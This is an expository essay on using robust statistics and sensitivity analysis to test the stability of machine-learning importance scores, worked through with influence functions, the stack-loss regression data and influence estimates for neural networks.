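# Sensitivity Analysis and Robust Statistics as Tests of the Stability of Model Explanations

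## Importance scores as estimates that small changes can move

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data are wrong or a method's assumptions are only roughly true. Sensitivity analysis is the study of how the output of a calculation responds to changes in its inputs. Statisticians and engineers developed these tools for averages, regression coefficients and physical simulations. The same tools apply to the newer scores that analysts compute to explain machine-learning models.

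A fitted model is a rule that turns inputs into predictions, using adjustable numbers (parameters) set from data. A bank might fit one to its past loans to predict an applicant's probability of default from income, debts and age. People usually explain such predictions with importance scores, which measure how much an input variable, a training example or a part of the model matters to a prediction or to accuracy. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as a 0.31 probability of default for one applicant, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole population of applicants.

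Permutation importance is the accuracy a model loses when an analyst shuffles one variable's values across the observations. A saliency map gives every pixel of an image a score, often the gradient of the model's output with respect to that pixel (how fast the output changes as the pixel changes). A Shapley value is a variable's contribution to a prediction, averaged over all the orders in which the variables could be added. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, classify permutation importance as global and the other two as local. They turn local scores into a global score by summing them over every point in the training set.

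All of these scores are statistical estimates. They come from a finite set of data, and slightly different data would have given slightly different, or sometimes very different, scores.

### What goes into an explanation

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, treat an explanation as a statistic of a function. A sample mean takes a data set and returns one number. An explanation, on their definition, takes a model, a distribution of inputs and one particular case, and returns a short list of numbers. Their definition begins with a finished model. The chapter *Influential Instances* begins one step earlier and treats the model itself as a function of its training data. Add the choices that the analyst makes along the way, and the procedure has four inputs. A small change means something different for each:

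- Training data: delete, replace or resample some rows, fit the model again, and explain the new model.
- Model: swap it for another that predicts about as well, perhaps one of the same kind that started training from a different random seed.
- The case: raise the applicant's income by one per cent, or add faint noise to an image, and leave the model alone.
- Settings: change the explanation method, its random seed, the number of samples it takes, or the reference population against which it compares the case.

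A deliberate small change of any of these sorts is a perturbation. The stability of an explanation is how little it changes under a perturbation of a stated kind and size. Both need stating because an explanation may barely change when noise is added to the case but change a lot when the bank refits its model on next month's loans. Since another method may divide the same prediction differently, Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Signed Evidence Flow*, want analysts to report their scores together with the rule that produced them.

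### Influence and breakdown

Robust statistics has exact measures for the first kind of change, a change to the data. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, traces the problem to a 1960 paper by John Tukey, who was apparently the first to recognise how sharply some standard procedures react to seemingly minor departures from their assumptions. Tukey worried specifically about departures that nobody would notice in the data. In his own 1964 paper on estimating the centre of a distribution, Peter Huber defined "approximately valid" mathematically. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls that paper the founding paper of the "stability theory of statistical procedures".

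The theory treats an estimate as a functional $T(F)$, a rule that takes a whole distribution $F$ and returns a number. The mean is one such rule and the median is another. For a sample of $n$ observations, $F$ is simply the distribution that puts weight $1/n$ on each. Contamination then has a simple form:

$$F_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon H$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, 95 per cent of the observations come from $F$ and 5 per cent from $H$, which can be any distribution.

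Frank Hampel introduced the influence function in his 1968 thesis, and Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, developed it as essentially the first derivative of an estimate. Let all the contamination sit at a single point $x$, and write $\Delta_x$ for the distribution with all its weight there. The influence function is the rate at which the estimate moves as that point gains a little weight:

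$$\mathrm{IF}(x;T,F)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0^+}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon\Delta_x\big)-T(F)}{\varepsilon}$$

The gross-error sensitivity, $\gamma^*=\sup_x|\mathrm{IF}(x;T,F)|$, is the largest absolute value of the influence function over all $x$. If $\gamma^*$ is finite, no single bad value, however extreme, can move the estimate at a rate greater than $\gamma^*$.

The breakdown point deals with large amounts of bad data. It too goes back to Hampel's thesis, and David Donoho and Huber gave it the form most people now use in a 1983 paper. Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors*, write it as

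$$\varepsilon^*(T,X)=\min\Big\{\tfrac{m}{n}:\ \sup_{X'}\,\big|T(X')-T(X)\big|=\infty\Big\}$$

where $X'$ runs over all samples that differ from $X$ in at most $m$ of the $n$ observations. In words, it is the smallest fraction of the data that, once replaced by arbitrary values, can carry the estimate anywhere. Conventions differ slightly. The lecture notes *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) use the largest fraction an estimate survives, which is one observation fewer.

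### Five numbers

The mean and median of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 are both 4. If a typing error turns the 6 into 600, the median is still 4, but the mean becomes 122.8, which is far from all five observations.

The influence function of the mean takes one line. Contaminating $F$ at $x$ gives a mean of $(1-\varepsilon)T(F)+\varepsilon x$, so the change is $\varepsilon\,(x-T(F))$, and dividing by $\varepsilon$ leaves

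$$\mathrm{IF}(x;\text{mean},F)=x-T(F)$$

For the original five numbers and a new value of 600, the derivative is $600-4=596$. The mean is linear in $\varepsilon$, so the derivative gives the exact change even for a large step. Adding 600 as a sixth observation gives it weight 1/6 and raises the mean by 596/6, or about 99.3. Because $x$ is unbounded, the gross-error sensitivity of the mean is infinite.

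For the median, suppose first that $F$ is smooth, with density $f$ and median $m$, and put the contamination somewhere above $m$. Write $F(t)$ for the share of probability at or below $t$. The new median $m_\varepsilon$ must satisfy $(1-\varepsilon)F(m_\varepsilon)=\tfrac12$. Differentiating at $\varepsilon=0$ gives $-F(m)+f(m)\,m'=0$, and since $F(m)=\tfrac12$, the rate of change $m'$ is $1/(2f(m))$. Contamination below $m$ gives the same rate with a minus sign. Hence

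$$\mathrm{IF}(x;\text{median},F)=\frac{\operatorname{sign}(x-m)}{2f(m)}$$

The influence of a value $x$ on the median depends only on which side of the median $x$ falls, not on how far away it is. If 7 and 600 are both above the median, they have the same influence. For a standard normal distribution, the median's gross-error sensitivity is about 1.25.

The formula does not apply directly to the five numbers because they have no density, but the median is easy to calculate by hand. If 600 receives weight $\varepsilon$, the values up to 4 hold $\tfrac35(1-\varepsilon)$ of the total weight, which is at least half when $\varepsilon\le\tfrac16$. The median does not move until $\varepsilon$ passes $\tfrac16$, when it jumps to 5. Rankings of variables behave similarly, in that scores can change a lot without affecting the order, and then a small further change can swap two variables.

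Replacing one of the five observations can move the mean arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is 1/5. If any two are replaced, the median still lies between 2 and 6, because three genuine values remain. If three are replaced by a million, the median becomes a million, so its breakdown point is 3/5. As the sample grows, the mean's breakdown point approaches 0 and the median's approaches 1/2. Rousseeuw (2019), in *Robust Statistics*, explains why an estimate of the centre that shifts and rescales along with the data cannot have a breakdown point above about one half: when outliers are the majority, they cannot be identified from the data alone.

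An outlier can also distort the estimates used to detect it, as Rousseeuw's example shows. Nine of ten people have log incomes between 9.52 and 10.47, and the tenth has 15.21. Including the tenth person raises the mean from 9.97 to 10.49, but the median only from 9.96 to 9.98. It also raises the standard deviation from 0.27 to 1.68, which puts that person just 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, inside the usual cut-off of 3. Measured with the median and the interquartile range, the distance is 31. An analyst who screens the data with a non-robust fit may therefore find nothing to remove.

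Huber thought uncritical insistence on a breakdown point near 50 per cent was just as foolish as uncritical use of a procedure with one below 5 per cent. A method's breakdown point also depends on the sample. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give a sample of eleven numbers, five of them equal to 1.3, and measure its spread by the median distance from the median. Changing one of the other values to 1.3 makes six of the eleven identical and reduces the measured spread to zero, which counts as breakdown for a measure of spread. Breakdown therefore takes only one changed observation in this sample, compared with five in a sample of eleven without ties.

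The breakdown point is also hard to apply to importance rankings, because its definition requires an estimate that can grow without bound, and a variable's rank among ten is limited to ten values. Defining one for a ranking requires deciding which change counts as breakdown, for instance a different variable taking first place.

### Local and global, average and worst

The influence function is a derivative at $\varepsilon=0$, so it describes the effect of small contamination. For the median at a standard normal distribution, Rousseeuw gives the exact largest shift that any contamination of size $\varepsilon$ can cause, $\Phi^{-1}\big(1/(2-2\varepsilon)\big)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The table compares this shift with the linear approximation, $1.25\,\varepsilon$, to show how small $\varepsilon$ must be for the approximation to hold.

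| Contaminated fraction | Largest possible shift of the median | Forecast from the influence function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.125 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The forecast is good at first, but by 40 per cent it is only about half the true figure. *Short course on robust statistics* reproduces a similar rule of thumb from a standard textbook by Hampel and colleagues. For simple estimates of a centre, extrapolation from the influence function is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point (0.125 for the median) and usable up to about half of it.

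The same contrast exists for a model's inputs. Local sensitivity is the derivative at one point, and global sensitivity is how much the output varies over a whole range. If $y=x^2$, the derivative at $x=0$ is zero, yet $y$ runs from 0 to 1 as $x$ runs from −1 to 1. Sobol' indices, which divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs, are global measures. The words "local" and "global" also have a second meaning. A "local explanation" is an explanation of a single case, whether or not it uses derivatives. A gradient saliency map is local in both senses, while a Shapley value explains one case by comparing model outputs that may be far apart.

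A different question is whether to report the typical change or the largest. Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026), in *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, define both. An estimate has worst-case stability $\beta$ if changing any one observation, in any data set, moves it by at most $\beta$. Average-case stability requires only that the change be small on average over which observation goes, though the data set as a whole may still be the least favourable one. (Privacy researchers call the worst-case quantity "global sensitivity", which is a third use of the word.)

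The leave-one-out effect of an observation is the change in an estimate when that observation is removed. Cook's distance, an old regression diagnostic, summarises such effects on a model's predictions. In the corrupted sample 2, 3, 4, 5, 600, removing 600 moves the mean by 119.3, while removing any other value moves it by about 30. The average effect is 47.7, so the largest is 2.5 times the average. When exactly one value lies above the mean, this ratio is $n/2$ for a sample of $n$ values, so in a table of a thousand rows the worst row would have 500 times the average effect. An analyst who reports only the average would see almost no sign of that row's influence. The median of the five-number sample moves by at most 0.5 when any one value is removed.

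Many explanations are short lists of variables. Chakraborty and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that no algorithm required to return a sparse answer, one with only a few non-zero entries, can be stable in the worst case. Average-case stability is easier to achieve, and bagging, which averages models fitted to many resampled copies of the data, does so in fairly general settings. So there may be no method that can guarantee a top-five list will survive every possible change to one row of the data.

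### Resampling the data and comparing rankings

The bootstrap changes more of a large data set than deleting one row at a time does. The analyst draws $n$ observations from the original $n$ with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all, then repeats the whole analysis on the new set. After many repetitions, the spread of the results estimates how much they would have varied with fresh data.

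Bootstrapping the values 2, 3, 4, 5, 600 shows how heavily the mean depends on 600. A resample of five draws omits 600 with probability $(4/5)^5$, about 33 per cent, and its mean is then at most 5. In every other resample, the mean is at least 121.6. The median is 600 only when that value is drawn three or more times, which happens in about 6 per cent of resamples.

With importance scores each resample yields a ranking, and the analyst needs a number for how well two rankings agree. One family of measures is rank correlation, which uses the whole list. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the two usual formulas. For $d$ variables with ranks $R_i$ and $\tilde R_i$, Spearman's coefficient is

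$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i (R_i-\tilde R_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

Kendall's coefficient is $\tau=(C-D)/\binom d2$, where $C$ is the number of pairs of variables in the same order in both rankings and $D$ is the number in opposite orders. Both coefficients range from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

The other family looks only at the head of the list. Top-k overlap is the share of the first $k$ entries that the two rankings have in common. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared entries by the number of distinct entries in the two top-k sets together, so it penalises a mismatch more. Suppose the first analysis ranks five variables A, B, C, D, E, and compare two possible reruns:

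| Rerun | Spearman | Kendall | Top-1 overlap | Top-3 overlap | Top-3 Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D, E | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, E, D, C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The first rerun has a higher rank correlation with the original, but the second is closer for someone who wants to know the single most important variable.

Real analyses show the same disagreement between measures. In *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026), 100 bootstrap runs on synthetic vehicle data gave a Kendall correlation of only 0.22 over the full list, while the top eight variables were the same every time (Jaccard 1.00). The changes in rank were all in the middle and at the bottom of the list, which a top-eight chart would not show. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes the opposite pattern in reruns of SHAP, a popular method for estimating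 Shapley values, on a credit data set. Practically none of the comparisons exceeded the baseline for disagreement when measured by the distance between the lists of scores, but between 10 and 65 per cent did when measured by top-3 Jaccard, depending on the setting. When several variables have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the numbers can reorder them.

*A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) bootstrapped health records and compared lists of the 100 diagnosis codes most useful for predicting opioid use disorder. The most stable method had a Jaccard score of 0.98, or about 99 shared codes out of 100. Elastic Net, a regression that shrinks coefficients and drops some variables, scored 0.69, or about 82 shared codes. This is probably because many diagnoses occur together, and when two codes carry the same information, the regression can keep either.

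Randomness in training can also move importance scores, and it is useful to test its effect separately from that of changes in the data. *Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain* (2026) tested both in random forests, models that combine many decision trees grown with some randomness. The experimenters scored candidate variables 20 times with only the random seeds changed, and 20 times on random subsamples of 80 per cent of the training data. For the most reproducible score, the average Spearman correlation between runs was 0.62 in the first test and 0.61 in the second. Changing only the seed, which is arbitrary, therefore disturbed the ranking about as much as discarding a fifth of the data.

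### Stability and faithfulness

None of these measures tests whether an explanation is correct. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning. It distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, since a fluent, persuasive explanation can leave out the computations that produced the output. Stability is also distinct from faithfulness. A procedure that names income as the top variable for every model and every applicant is perfectly stable but worthless. Chakraborty and colleagues make the equivalent point about estimation, noting that an algorithm that always returns the same constant has ideal stability but no statistical value.

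An explanation can also be unstable because the model itself is, which is easier to overlook. Suppose the bank refits its model on resampled loans, and the new model relies on debts where the old one relied on income. A faithful explanation has to change too, and a smoother explanation method would only hide the change in the model.

Gan and colleagues nevertheless argue that an interpretation must be stable to be trusted, because a finding that changes dramatically under small perturbations is unlikely to be reliable. How far this holds depends on what the finding is about. It holds if a biologist reads the ranking as a discovery about a disease, because the disease did not change between one random split of the data and the next. If an auditor wants to know why one deployed model refused one applicant, a different ranking from a refitted model does not matter, but a different ranking from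 a second run of the explainer on the same model does. In Gan and colleagues' large comparison on tabular data, interpretations were notably less stable than predictions, and predictive accuracy had no association with the stability of interpretations, so a good test score is not evidence of a stable explanation.

Stability is appealing partly because measuring it takes only repetition and no knowledge of the correct explanation. Faithfulness, by contrast, has no agreed measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the tests in use require substantially different things, and that the same explanation can pass one and fail another.

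## The stack-loss data: how four of 21 observations change the weight of a variable

The coefficients of a linear regression fully specify the model, so an analyst who reports them as importance scores describes it exactly. The remaining question is whether those scores are stable. Statisticians have argued for decades about how stable the coefficients are for one small dataset, the stack-loss data, which K. A. Brownlee included in a 1965 textbook.

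The table covers 21 days at a plant that oxidised ammonia to nitric acid. The outcome, stack loss, is the ammonia that escaped unconverted, in parts per thousand. The three explanatory variables are air flow (the rate at which the plant ran), the temperature of the cooling water in the absorption tower, and the concentration of the circulating acid, which is coded so that 89 stands for 58.9 per cent, according to *Brownlee's Stack Loss Plant Data*.

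Least squares picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the observed outcome minus the model's prediction. The SAS Institute's *Robust Regression Examples* (1999) gives one fit to all 21 days and another that leaves out days 1, 3, 4 and 21, which most published analyses treat as outliers. *Valid Inference Corrected for Outlier Removal* (Chen and Bien, 2017) reports the same coefficients as the SAS document for each fit.

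Air flow and water temperature are measured in different units, so the last two columns of the table show each coefficient multiplied by the variable's standard deviation over the 21 days (9.17, 3.16 and 5.36). This product is the change in predicted stack loss when that variable rises by one standard deviation.

| Variable | Coefficient, 21 days | Coefficient, 17 days | Times SD, 21 days | Times SD, 17 days |
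|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air flow | 0.716 | 0.798 | 6.56 | 7.31 |
| Water temperature | 1.295 | 0.577 | 4.09 | 1.82 |
| Acid concentration | −0.152 | −0.067 | −0.82 | −0.36 |

Water temperature loses more than half its weight between the two fits. Air flow is 1.6 times as important as water temperature in the first fit and 4 times as important in the second, but the order of the three variables stays the same, so the rank correlation between the fits would be 1. The largest raw coefficient changes from water temperature's to air flow's, but the order of the raw coefficients depends on the units and means little.

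### Deleting one day

The effect of removing a day depends on its residual and its leverage. Write $x_i$ for day $i$'s explanatory values, with a 1 in front for the intercept, and $X$ for the table of all such rows. The leverage of day $i$ is

$$h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$$

A day's leverage is the amount by which its fitted value rises if its observed outcome rises by one. It is large when the day's explanatory values are far from those of the other days. The leverages add up to the number of coefficients, here four, so the average over the 21 days is 0.19.

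Nobody needs to refit the model to find the leave-one-out effect. Let $\hat\beta_{(i)}$ be the coefficients without day $i$, and let $d_i$ be the error those coefficients make in predicting day $i$. If day $i$'s outcome had matched that prediction, adding the day back would have changed nothing. The real outcome differs from it by $d_i$, and least squares is linear in the outcomes, so the coefficients move by $(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i d_i$ and the fitted value moves by $h_i d_i$. The ordinary residual $e_i$ is what remains of the error, $(1-h_i)d_i$. Therefore

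$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{(i)}=\frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,e_i}{1-h_i}$$

This is exact, unlike an extrapolation from the influence function. Day 21 has a residual of −7.24 and a leverage of 0.285, so $d_{21}$ is −7.24/0.715, or −10.12. The water-temperature entry of $(X^\top X)^{-1}x_{21}$ is −0.0473. Its product with $d_{21}$ is 0.479, so the water-temperature coefficient without day 21 should be 1.295 − 0.479 = 0.816, up to rounding. Chen and Bien refitted the model without that day and got 0.8166, so day 21 alone accounts for two-thirds of the coefficient's fall.

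In 1977 the statistician R. Dennis Cook combined the residual and the leverage into one number per row. Cook's distance is the sum of squared changes in all the model's predictions when row $i$ goes, divided by the number of coefficients $p$ and the estimated error variance $s^2$:

$$D_i=\frac{e_i^2}{p\,s^2}\cdot\frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2}$$

With $p=4$ and $s^2=10.52$, day 21 scores 1.245 × 0.556 = 0.69. Day 1 comes next at 0.15, followed by days 3 and 4 at 0.13 each.

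### How outliers hide one another

Day 21 stands out on Cook's distance, but a formal test of the days one at a time finds no outliers. Duke University's *Regression Diagnostics in R/S-Plus* divides each day's residual by a standard error estimated from the other 20 days. Day 21 has the largest result, 3.33, which is below the cut-off of 3.60 that applies because the test picks the most extreme of 21 days.

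This is called masking, where several outliers together distort the fit, so that each looks ordinary when measured against it. The table shows the residuals of the four days under each fit, divided by that fit's typical error. The typical error is 3.24 for the fit to all 21 days and 1.25 for the fit to the other 17.

| Day | Fit to all 21 days | Fit to the other 17 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.96 |
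| 3 | 1.40 | 5.13 |
| 4 | 1.76 | 6.53 |
| 21 | −2.23 | −6.89 |

A common rule flags anything beyond 2.5. None of the four days reaches that threshold in the first column, and all four are far past it in the second. Some of that increase would occur whichever days were left out, because a model predicts rows it was not fitted to less well. But the masking is also visible when only one day is removed, since leaving out day 21 raises day 4's score on the Duke test from 2.05 to 3.39.

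In this table, Cook's distance ranks these four days highest, but it is hard to know where to set the cutoff. Chen and Bien flagged days whose distance was at least $\lambda/n$. With $\lambda=4$ they flagged only day 21, with 3 they flagged days 1 and 21, with 2 they flagged these four days, and with 1 they flagged eight.

Masking here hides the fact that the four days are outliers more than it hides their effect on the water temperature coefficient. By the deletion formula, removing day 1, 3, 4 or 21 alone changes that coefficient by −0.04, 0.00, −0.21 and −0.48. The sum is −0.72, and removing all four together also changes it by −0.72. The two need not agree in general, because removing one row changes both the residuals and the leverages of the others. Two rows that each have little effect when removed alone can therefore have a large effect when removed together.

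### Fits that resist bad days

One way round masking is to fit the majority of the days first and look for outliers afterwards. Huber's M-estimator does this by charging less for large residuals. It replaces the squared residual with

$$\rho(r)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 r^2 & |r|\le\lambda\\ \lambda|r|-\tfrac12\lambda^2 & |r|>\lambda\end{cases}$$

so that beyond $\lambda$ the penalty grows in a straight line. The coefficients then solve $\sum_i\psi(r_i)\,x_i=0$, where $\psi(r)$ is the residual capped at $\pm\lambda$. For estimating a centre, every $x_i$ equals 1 and the cap limits what any one observation can do. In a regression the capped residual is multiplied by $x_i$, which has no cap. One row with an absurd air-flow figure can dominate the sum and drag the fit towards itself, so the breakdown point is $1/n$, no better than that of least squares. Leroy and Rousseeuw, in *A New Algorithm for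 Resistant Regression*, note that earlier attempts to swap the square for another function had all failed to produce a high breakdown point.

Peter Rousseeuw's least median of squares, from 1984, chooses the coefficients that minimize the median of the squared residuals instead of their sum. His least trimmed squares minimizes the sum of only the smallest squared residuals, a little over half of them. For the stack-loss data, *Robust Regression Examples* uses the 13th smallest squared residual in the first method and the sum of the 13 smallest in the second. Either way, the eight largest residuals can be any size without affecting the criterion. With nine bad days, only 12 good ones remain, so at least one bad day must be among the 13, which puts the breakdown point at 9/21, or 43 per cent. In large samples it approaches 50 per cent.

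To find the least-median fit, the program takes four days, fits the four coefficients exactly to them, and computes the criterion for all 21 days. It then repeats this for other sets of four, and it can try every set because there are only 5,985. The least-median fit has coefficients of 0.75, 0.5 and 0 for the three variables, and days 1, 3, 4 and 21 have scaled residuals above 2.5. Ordinary least squares on the other 17 days gives the 17-day fit in the first table.

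Least trimmed squares also flags day 2. Its final fit keeps 15 days and gives water temperature a coefficient of 0.45. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) instead classifies day 2 as a "good leverage point", meaning that its explanatory values are unusual but its outcome fits the pattern. Robust methods give water temperature much less weight than the full fit does, but the exact coefficient and the list of outliers vary by method.

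A method with a high breakdown point can still be unstable in other ways. Hoeting, Raftery and Madigan (1996), in *A method for simultaneous variable selection and outlier identification in linear regression*, caution that small changes to data near the center can move the least-median fit a long way. Later methods aim for both kinds of stability. *High finite-sample efficiency and robustness based on distance-constrained maximum likelihood* (2013) fitted several methods to all 21 days and measured their errors on the 17 undisputed ones. Least squares had a typical error of 1.92. The MM-estimator, which starts from a high-breakdown fit and refines it with an M-estimator, had a typical error of 1.10, almost the same as the 1.095 that least squares achieves when fitted to those 17 days alone.

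### Perturbing the assumptions

Deleting a row is an all-or-nothing change, and it tests only one part of the model. In 1986 Cook proposed local influence, a more general method that uses small changes. The analyst writes the model with a vector of small perturbations $\omega$, where $\omega_0$ means no change. The perturbations might be weights on the days or small errors in the thermometer readings. Ordinary regression assumes that every day's outcome is equally noisy, so giving day 21 a weight of 0.9 means assuming that its outcome was slightly noisier than the rest.

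*A log-Birnbaum-Saunders Regression Model with Asymmetric Errors* (2010) sets out the calculation. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the log-likelihood, which measures how well parameters $\theta$ fit the data, and let $\hat\theta_\omega$ be the best parameters under the perturbed model. The likelihood displacement is

$$LD(\omega)=2\{\ell(\hat\theta)-\ell(\hat\theta_\omega)\}$$

The likelihood displacement is zero at $\omega_0$ and cannot be negative, because $\hat\theta$ is already the best fit. Its slope at $\omega_0$ is therefore zero, so Cook used its curvature to measure sensitivity. The direction of greatest curvature is the combination of small changes to which the fit is most sensitive. Because this combination can involve several days at once, it can reveal influential groups that deleting one day at a time misses. For weights on the days, with the error variance $\sigma^2$ held fixed, the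 curvature for one day alone is $2e_i^2h_i/\sigma^2$, which uses the same quantities as Cook's distance. With the estimated variance, this curvature is 2.83 for day 21 and 0.79 for day 4.

The curvature depends on how the analyst scales the perturbation, so an error of one degree and an error of one standard deviation give different values. *Stability Analysis and Local Influence Diagnostics for an Extreme-Value Regression Model* (2025) addresses this drawback with a later version of the measure, which always lies between 0 and 1. This puts results on a common scale, but the analyst still has to decide which perturbations are realistic. *Perturbation selection and influence measures in local influence analysis* (2008) also points out that a large effect may come from influential observations or from a wrong model.

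### Bad days or informative days?

The four days left out of the 17-day fit may be the most informative in the table, so that fit is not necessarily the correct one. Three come at the start of the record and one at the end, which would fit a plant starting up or changing over. This is a guess, because the table doesn't record how the operators were running the plant. Hoeting and colleagues mention that earlier analysts had looked for a pattern over time, and that a squared term or an interaction between air flow and water temperature might fit better.

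Some of these days support that idea more than others. Day 4 had an air flow of 62, water at 24 degrees and a stack loss of 28. Days 7 and 8 had the same air flow and water temperature, with slightly stronger acid, and lost only 19 and 20. No curve in air flow and water temperature can explain that gap, so day 4 involves either an error or something the table leaves out, unless acid has a far larger effect than it does in any of the fits. Day 21 combined a high air flow of 70 with cool water at 20 degrees, and its loss was only 15, while day 3 had an air flow of 75, water at 25 degrees and a loss of 37. Someone may have misrecorded day 21, or cool water may reduce the loss a great deal when air flow is high, in which case deleting the day removes the only direct evidence of that effect.

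Deleting the four observations also makes the air-flow coefficient sensitive to one remaining day, day 2. Only four of the 21 days had an air flow above 62, and day 2 is the only one of them left in the 17-day fit. Its leverage in that fit is 0.70, against an average of 0.24. Removing it too would reduce the air-flow coefficient from 0.80 to 0.69, the value Leroy and Rousseeuw's program reports after giving day 2 zero weight. The water-temperature coefficient would barely change, from 0.58 to 0.57.

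A Bayesian analysis can account for uncertainty about which observations are outliers instead of settling the question beforehand. Duke University's *Regression Diagnostics in R* applies Hoeting and colleagues' method, which averages over many combinations of variables and outliers. The probability of being an outlier is 0.99 for day 21 and 0.91 for day 4, but only about one half for days 1 and 3. Water temperature belongs in the model with probability 0.61, and the second most probable model omits it. At least under this method's assumptions, the data support the four outliers less firmly than the consensus in the literature suggests.

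Analysts who delete days cannot treat the remaining ones as a fresh sample, because, as Chen and Bien show, choosing which rows to drop and testing the coefficients on the rest uses the same data twice. With the four days removed, the usual p-value for air flow is 0.000000025, while their corrected one is 0.0003. For water temperature, the correction raises the p-value from 0.004 to 0.007. Both variables remain significant, but the correction makes the evidence for air flow far weaker.

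Outside knowledge sometimes settles whether an outlier is an error. Hoeting and colleagues also analysed record times for 35 Scottish hill races, where the diagnostics singled out races 7 and 18. The time recorded for race 18 was wrong, and a referee supplied the correct one, 16 minutes and 7 seconds. Race 7 simply had the most climbing, 7,500 feet. Nobody has supplied a comparable correction for the ammonia plant data. Clyde, in *Outliers and Robust Regression*, asks whether there are scientific grounds for eliminating a case and suggests reporting the results both with and without it. For water temperature, that means reporting both 1.30 and 0.58.

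## Tracing a neural network's predictions to training examples

Unlike least squares, neural networks have no exact formula for the effect of deleting one training example, and refitting them is slow. *Influential Instances* calculates that if a model takes a day to train, retraining it without each of 1,000 examples in turn would take almost three years. The influence function estimates all of these leave-one-out effects from the original trained model. This gives importance scores for training examples instead of input variables, and an analyst explains a prediction by listing the examples that increased or decreased its error.

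### The formula for a fitted model

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought Hampel's influence function to modern machine learning. A loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ predicts an example $z$. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta)$$

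Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. The best parameters become $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$, which minimise $R(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0$$

where the gradient $\nabla$ is the list of slopes, one for each parameter. Differentiate this condition with respect to $\varepsilon$ and set $\varepsilon=0$. The first term changes only because the parameters move. The second contributes the gradient of $z$ itself, since everything else in it still carries a factor of $\varepsilon$. That leaves

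$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0
\qquad\text{and so}\qquad
\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

$H$ is the Hessian of the average loss, a square table with a row and a column for every parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the slope of the loss for one parameter changes as another parameter changes, and together the entries describe how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A single example can move the parameters a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but much less where it curves steeply, because moving them there would sharply raise the loss on the other examples.

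Removing $z$ means setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$. To get from the parameters to one prediction, multiply by the gradient of the loss on a test example:

$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z})-L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac1n\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A positive value means the test prediction would be worse without $z$. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum with positive curvature in every direction and that training has reached it.

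The mean is the simplest fitted model. It minimises the average of the loss $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$, whose gradient is $\theta-z$ and whose Hessian is 1. The mean of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 16 is 6, so the gradient for 16 is −10. The formula therefore estimates the mean without 16 as $6-10/5=4$, while the actual mean is 3.5.

The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature of all five terms, while only four remain after the removal. Still divided by five, those four have a curvature of 4/5. Dividing the estimated change of −2 by 4/5 gives −2.5, which restores 3.5. The divisor is one minus the leverage, since each of five numbers has a leverage of 1/5 in their mean. (For the mean, Hampel's derivative was exact because there the other observations gave up weight as the new one gained it. Here their weights stay fixed.)

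The deletion formula for least squares contains the same divisor. Without the divisor, the formula would show the water-temperature coefficient falling by 0.34 when day 21 is removed from the stack-loss data, but it actually falls by 0.48.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, extend this correction to other models. For logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, they divide each influence by $1-h_i$, where the leverage $h_i$ also depends on the predicted probability. They tested the method on image, sound and text data, including 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish with 2,048 features each, removing between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the examples. The plain influence function typically underestimated the effect of removal, while the rescaled one was close to the effect found by refitting. The two estimates agreed when examples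 far outnumbered features, or when a strong penalty kept the coefficients small.

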